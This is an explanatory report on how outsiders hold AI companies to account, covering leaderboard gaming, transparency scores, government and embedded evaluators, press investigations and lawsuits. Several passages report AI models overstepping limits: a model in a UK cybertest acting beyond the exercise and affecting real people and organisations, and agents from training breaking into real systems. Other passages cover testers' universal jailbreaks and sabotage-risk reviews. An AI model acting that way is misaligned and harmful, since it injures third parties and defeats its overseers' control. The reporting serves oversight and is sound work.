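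This practice can raise a company's score even if its versions are all equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from all contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company can use that data to train its models to please Arena's voters.

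LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could submit more versions, and that the study contained errors and a flawed simulation, but it accepted a recommendation to change how it selects models for contests. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The study also identified many unnamed models by asking them who had made them, which is not fully reliable. Readers could weigh both sides because much of the voting data was public, whereas nobody outside a developer can check its internal safety tests in this way.

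### What companies disclose

Academics can also measure how much companies reveal. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. Companies can submit their own answers. If they decline, the Stanford team searches public documents.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how the scoring works. A company can earn a point by naming the program that collects its training data from websites and explaining how site owners can opt out. OpenAI named its program, GPTBot, and disclosed that site owners can block it.

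The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM, which does not compete at the frontier, had the best score, 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared the lowest, 14. Among the leading American developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Meta fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, though stricter indicators may explain part of that. The scores measure disclosure, not safety, but they show how little a researcher can learn about the leading models from public documents.

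### Tests with special access

Government testers can get models without the safeguards that customers face, so they can measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and has since changed that practice. It disclosed the incident itself in August, more than two months before Anthropic published its analysis.

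Special access has also led to fixes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

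But a test shortly before release comes too late to catch harm that a model causes during training or internal use, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits if companies let more evaluators in, but its argument about timing is sound, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal training and testing.

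### Reading the private version

Evaluators who read internal documents can judge a company's reasoning and compare its private account with its public one. METR, a nonprofit, has done this several times with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of a report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

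METR's October review concerned misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably could not do serious harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone undetected. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

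Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that were only in the report's private version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

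The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement should reassure people less as time passes, because a model that is harmless because it lacks certain abilities may stop being harmless when it gains them. Anthropic had released newer models by December.

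### How METR measured the speed-up

For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

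The main measure was an index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and answers. It is less clear whether the same is true of messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. That figure depends much more on judgement than the estimate of the speed-up itself.

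Outsiders cannot check much of that judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is plausible, but readers have to take it largely on trust. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, state whether its findings depended on them, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

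On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure only slightly below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it obscured how close the company was to a factor of two, and only someone who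 had read both versions could point that out.

Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the company's stated reasons were broader.

### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, but the two companies' arrangements turned out quite different.

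| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Teams from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no cash from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
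| Access | "Employee-like" | A scope agreed with each group |
| Control over publication | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions and delays |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom than it had in the October review, when the company could have blocked publication. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. It is too early to know how narrow the redactions will be. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of the speed-up without most of the key evidence.

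OpenAI's programme gives each group a particular subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest recent run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inside of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

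Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of OpenAI's terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, the model's written reasoning and records of earlier tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, so OpenAI could use a model privately for months without the public learning what Transluce found. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

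Conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval before having substantive discussions with employees who are not on an agreed list. It cannot publish what employees reveal unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

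Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a legal duty to keep embedded evaluators, and Illinois's audit requirement will not change that. If either company ended an arrangement early, the evaluators could not see what happened next. The public would probably find out about the departure, because several of the groups have negotiated the right to describe the conditions of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. The evaluators can impose no penalty beyond the embarrassment that a sudden departure would cause the company.

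### Can evaluators judge a company they depend on?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

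Gyges also has doubts about METR's money. Free use of AI models can be worth a great deal, even if METR never accepts cash. METR received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A charity whose main donors are investors in Anthropic had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof. The essay's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Gyges considers this the least important objection and the lack of independence the most serious. Still, the arrangement differs greatly from banking, where banks cannot dismiss government examiners.

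METR publicly criticized Anthropic several times in 2026, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company. It said that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and that the company had been less open about its speed-up than it could have been. But METR agreed in both of its autumn reviews that the immediate risk was low. Neither review tested how Anthropic would respond if METR found a model too dangerous to use, or whether METR would risk its access by publishing such a finding.

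The main argument for accepting this dependence is that almost nobody else can get access. Developers have good reasons not to publish details that would help attackers, so Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary and showing the sensitive parts to trusted outsiders, who can find things the company missed. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

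Even preparing records for an outside evaluator can help a developer find incidents it missed. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic might have found the fourth case eventually, but the outside request brought it to light sooner.

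Evaluators can also pass what they learn to institutions with more power, as METR's president, Chris Painter, did when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026). Congress can issue subpoenas but has few people who could interpret a developer's training records, and METR, which has those experts, has no power to demand the records.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and test models without an invitation, which weakens the argument that only evaluators invited by developers can get access. The Commission has yet to show that it can examine a developer's internal work as closely as METR has, so for now the voluntary arrangements are worth having. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only through later laws. A similar law for AI could let a public body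 choose the evaluators, collect their fees from the industry and decide which redactions are justified. Evaluators would still need a developer's cooperation to understand its systems, but the developer could no longer dismiss them for reporting something it disliked.

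## What has journalism made AI companies change?

News stories have helped push AI companies to release former employees from gag clauses, rewrite chatbot rules and withdraw a product from teenagers. Reporters, unlike evaluators, do not need a company's invitation, and the company cannot redact what they publish. But their influence depends on what readers do. Employees can confront their managers, customers can leave, investors can sell their shares, legislators can open inquiries and injured people can sue.

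Readers of a news report may take anywhere from hours to years to act on it. In November 2026, West Virginia's attorney general sued Snap over My AI, a chatbot available to all Snapchat users, including children, since April 2023. The complaint cites tests reported by the *Washington Post* in which the chatbot told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). Snap has not yet answered the allegations in court.

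Members of Congress also learn about court cases through the press. In March 2026, three Republican senators asked Meta whether *Time* magazine's account of court filings about child safety was accurate (Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley, 2026).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox first reported on the exit agreement that put departing OpenAI employees' equity at risk. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

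Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published internal documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023, as Business Insider reported. The papers gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity. His signature made the practice harder to dismiss as an oversight by junior staff, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

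OpenAI executives answered employees' questions at a meeting on the day the second story appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, less than a week after the first story, OpenAI promised former staff that it would not cancel their equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it, except those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, a spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

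Former employees could check whether OpenAI kept its word, and several discussed this in the comments on *Non disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Piper wrote there that about half a dozen people she had interviewed before the change had since told her that OpenAI had released them. She had not heard from anyone it had wrongly left out. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive a notice, but those she knew of could get a release by asking.

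The release did not free the former employees to reveal everything they knew. One wrote in the same discussion that confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism of AI companies. Another still felt unable to mention the release until OpenAI gave permission, because the original agreement was secret.

Congress added pressure after the main change. In July, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, that cited Vox and asked the company to confirm it would not enforce the agreements. OpenAI did so, again excepting mutual agreements. Grassley's staff asked for the employment contracts but had not received them by 1 August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint from the *Washington Post*.

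In April 2025, 12 former employees criticised OpenAI in a court filing that supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about the exit agreements. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. The filing does not show that all 12 had been under the agreement, but the clause would have discouraged this kind of public criticism.

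### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's reprint of the story.

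The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Reuters then found passages in a Meta document that permitted such conversations, which made it harder for the company to call them malfunctions. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Meta therefore changed its rules in response to questions alone, before the story appeared. Few cases of press influence are this clear, because the company itself gave the reason for the change.

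Meta refused to release the new rules, so outsiders could not check them. It also did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged. The rules allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people", and Meta did not comment on that example.

Hawley opened a Senate investigation the next morning, announcing it in his office's *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025). Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and show who had decided to revise the rules, when and why. In a letter, 44 state attorneys general urged AI companies to protect children better. Texas opened its own inquiry into Meta's chatbots within days, though that inquiry concerned misleading claims about mental health support.

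Two weeks after the story, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. It also restricted their access to sexualised characters such as "Step Mom". A spokesperson called these "interim changes" and admitted the earlier approach had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

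The Senate inquiry moved more slowly. Meta handed over some documents but missed the deadline for the rest, and Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. After the September hearing that Zuckerberg declined to attend, Hawley asked several other technology companies for their chatbot policies.

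In October, Meta next promised that parents would be able to block their children's chats with AI characters from early 2026 (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). In January 2026, before delivering those controls, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The company's account, last updated in April, gives no date for the characters' return. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant, and the suspension cannot block every teenager who claims to be an adult.

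The suspension of the characters for teenagers is better evidence of a change than the rewritten rules, because anyone with a teenager's account can check it. It is harder to say how much of a part Reuters played in the suspension. Meta announced it five months after the story and days before a trial in New Mexico over the company's protection of children. By then senators, attorneys general and parents were putting pressure on Meta, and the story had helped create much of that pressure.

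Reuters deserves less credit for Meta's $18 billion settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026. The settlement's main terms limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The states had sued in 2023, two years before Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot rules, as the Free Speech Center notes.

### Investigations in 2026

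The reporting with the largest visible consequences in 2026 was the coverage of Jensen Huang and Megaspeed, which prompted the House inquiry into Nvidia.

A *WIRED* investigation in June found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI responded to talk of suicide, drugs and sex (Constantin, 2026, *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*). Testing a rival's chatbot is not clearly wrong, and could protect children if the results led to fixes. Nobody has yet traced a change at any of these companies to the story, but legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers learned from it that Meta might hold useful evidence about its competitors, which they could now request.

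In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Attorneys general can demand company records, so they may be able to establish what happened. But the investigation had only just become public, and its existence doesn't show that the reports are true.

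### A story that did not slow OpenAI down

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. A company representative told the newspaper that OpenAI had "squeezed" the tests into a week. Employees had objected to the schedule, and the *Post* reported that it had undermined a safety pledge OpenAI made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

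Grassley cited the story in his letter about whistleblowers. OpenAI told other senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks, but that did not show whether the experts had enough time. The model stayed on sale. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, whereas one tester had been given six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but the company had not given testers more time in response to the *Post*'s story.

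OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the exit clause, and keeping it angered the engineers the company most needed to retain. Longer safety tests, the change at issue in the other OpenAI story, would have delayed products in a competitive market. Any reader could also understand the exit agreement, whereas few could judge how long a safety test should take.

OpenAI's answer to the senators included another promise that outsiders cannot check. It said it would keep its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The company had made that commitment to a team working on the long-term control of AI, which it disbanded in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. Without OpenAI's internal accounts, reporters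 can do little more than compare the company's statements with what former employees remember.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have measured the effect of the press on companies more carefully outside AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

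They also found that journalists who exposed fraud benefited in large cases, where a big story could make a career. That incentive exists in AI reporting because the companies are famous. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* praises their work for revealing the company's willingness to expose users to scams and AI manipulation.

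The percentages do not apply to AI. The study could count only detected frauds, and fraud is illegal, while many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. Fraud also leaves traces in accounts that auditors and investors read, but outsiders cannot see comparable records of AI safety tests. Employees and reporters may therefore matter even more in AI, though they may also miss more.

In a second study, *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter tracked listed companies' local facilities before and after a newspaper closed, and compared them with facilities elsewhere. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The researchers concluded that local economic decline did not explain the result. They counted only violations that regulators caught, so the true increase could be larger if newspapers had also been helping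 regulators find them.

This is better evidence that the press deters misconduct than any single scandal, because it also includes companies that behaved well to avoid a story. It applies most directly to AI companies' data centres, which need local permits and use local water and power. It is weaker evidence about model testing in San Francisco, which national reporters cover but cannot observe.

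### Leaks, access and smaller newsrooms

The Vox, Reuters and *Post* stories all depended on insiders or internal documents, and sources take serious risks. In the fraud study, 82% of the named employees who exposed their companies said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Meta has pursued a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, in arbitration since she published a critical memoir. In 2026, Hawley demanded records of Meta's legal fees in the case, according to his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*. An AI engineer who sees such a dispute may reasonably decide to keep quiet, regardless of legal protections.

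Leaks also give an uneven picture. People are more likely to talk after a quarrel or a resignation, so a company with loyal staff can look safer than it is. Companies also give reporters interviews and early access to new models, but they can withdraw both from reporters they dislike. This access is more useful for product coverage than for a story the company wants to prevent.

Investigations take months, and fewer journalists now have that time. Employment in American newspaper newsrooms fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. The *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff in February 2026.

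Technical knowledge is scarcer still. A general reporter could see what was wrong with Meta's chatbot rules, but would need help to judge whether a developer had chosen the right test for a dangerous ability. The experts who could help often work for AI companies, used to work for them or hope to. Published reviews by outside evaluators such as METR provide some of that help by giving reporters an independent reading of complicated evidence.

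### Publishers with a stake in AI

Many publishers now do business with the companies their reporters cover. On 22 May 2024, the day Vox published OpenAI's internal documents, News Corp announced that it would license its journalism to OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox's parent company signed a deal with OpenAI a week later.

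Other publishers have sued AI developers, including the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and then licensed its work to Amazon in 2025. A publisher that earns money from a developer has a reason to protect the relationship, and one that is suing may gain if the public thinks badly of the defendant.

Publishers reply that their business deals do not influence their newsrooms. Vox discloses its agreement and says its "reporting remains editorially independent". The *Times* discloses its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI. Some reporting supports these assurances. The *Financial Times* had a licensing deal with OpenAI when it published the story about shorter safety tests, and so did *WIRED*'s owner, Condé Nast, when the magazine reported that OpenAI was reluctant to publish research on job losses. These examples show that a deal does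 not prevent critical coverage, but they cannot show whether editors at other publications dropped or softened a story.

Nobody seems to have measured how AI licensing deals affect coverage, but studies of advertising offer a comparison. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them, but found no such pattern in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly.

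A licensing contract may give a company less month-to-month influence than advertising does, because it usually runs for years and the company cannot easily cancel it over one article. But few companies can pay for such licences, so a struggling publisher may worry about renewal. The research is good reason to watch smaller publications especially closely.

Ownership creates a more direct conflict of interest. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post* and founded Amazon, which builds frontier models and is a major investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he told the newspaper's opinion section to support personal liberties and free markets. This shows that he is willing to direct opinion, but not that he interferes with news. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show whose guests often include AI executives. OpenAI said the show would keep its editorial independence, but put it under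 Lehane, who runs the company's political strategy. TBPN was never a major source of investigations, so the purchase did little to reduce public scrutiny, but it gave OpenAI a friendly place to answer other outlets' reporting.

Charities now pay for some of the specialist reporting that newsrooms cannot afford. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and places them in news organisations. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, helps fund the center and is the main funder of the AI publication Transformer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discloses the foundation's funding of both organisations and its close links with Anthropic, where the foundation's founder and former chief executive now works.

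Tarbell says that its donors have no control over the journalism it supports. The Transformer article is a small piece of evidence for this, because it criticises ideas about China that Anthropic's chief executive has promoted and names the foundation among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Still, a funder can influence coverage by choosing which subjects to support. Coefficient Giving concentrates on catastrophic risks, and reporters it helps to pay for may spend more time on those than on wages, copyright or local pollution. Disclosing the grants lets readers take this into account, but stories that such a funder does not choose would still need money from other sources.

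## What can lawsuits make AI companies do?

Unlike newspapers and congressional committees, courts can order an AI company to pay for harm it has caused or to stop causing it. Between 2023 and December 2026, lawsuits cost AI companies a lot of money and made thousands of pages of internal records public. The lawsuits had much less effect on how companies test and release their models, because most cases about testing and release have settled, failed on other grounds or not yet reached trial.

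### From complaint to remedy

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, and at first the company has to do little more than respond to it and keep records that might be relevant. But complaints are usually public, so customers, reporters and legislators can read the allegations long before a jury hears them.

The company typically responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Many suits end at this stage. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again. A claim that might have succeeded can also fail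 because the complaint is unclear. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code lost on appeal because they had not made clear that they objected to what went into the AI system.

If the suit survives, full discovery begins. After that, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. Most cases settle before trial, partly because discovery is expensive and partly because the company may not want a jury to see what it handed over.

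The usual remedy is money. A judge can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. To get one before trial, plaintiffs normally have to show that they are likely to win and that without the order they would suffer harm that money could not repair. Few plaintiffs manage this. In March 2025, for example, a judge refused to block OpenAI's change of corporate structure while Elon Musk's suit against the company continued.

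| Case | Position in December 2026 | Paid | Disclosed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Settlement approved in July; appeals filed in August | $1.5 billion | Records of how Anthropic collected books | Anthropic must destroy pirated files |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | No ruling on fair use as of November | No damages | 20 million chat records, to the plaintiffs only | OpenAI kept deleted chats for several months |
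| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled in January | Undisclosed | Little beyond the court filings | Under-18s lost open-ended chats |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | No known verdict | No known payment | A weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards | Parental controls |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Musk lost in May and promised an appeal | No damages | Thousands of pages of emails and testimony | Little |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Agreements with OpenAI since October 2025 | No penalty | The terms of the agreements | A safety committee can stop releases |

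### Copyright: a large payment and an open question

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

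The ruling on piracy gave the authors great leverage. Copyright owners can claim fixed damages without proving a financial loss, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. At that rate, 7 million books would cost more than $1 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle rather than risk damages on that scale. Its real exposure was smaller because many of the files were duplicates or had no registered copyright. For the 482,460 works in the settlement, the maximum would have been about $72 billion, 48 times what Anthropic agreed to pay.

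A new judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the usual statutory minimum, and records claims for 91.3% of the works. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, according to the Authors Guild. Payment has been slow. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and that two appeals by law firms over fees and a third by a class member over the terms could delay payouts.

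Anthropic did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past copying of the listed works, so authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The lesson for other developers was to buy books before training on them, as Anthropic had already started to do. In "Project Panama", described in documents unsealed in January 2026, it bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup had found the scanning lawful. According to the *Washington Post*, Anthropic wrote in an internal document that it did not want this work to be known.

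Alsup's view of training does not bind other judges. The authors' separate case against Meta is still active, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The *New York Times* has been litigating the same question against OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023. Other publishers and authors have joined that case, asserting rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on summary judgment in early November. The Justice Department has sided with the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

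The *Times* case has constrained OpenAI even without a judgment. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chat records, stripped of identifying details, so that they could search for copied articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost in January 2026. ChatGPT's users lose some privacy as a result, and the public learns little because only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can examine the records.

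### Deaths and injuries

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, and she declined at that early stage to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. Other families could now cite a decision that applied product liability to a chatbot. Product liability helps them because they do not have to prove that the company intended harm.

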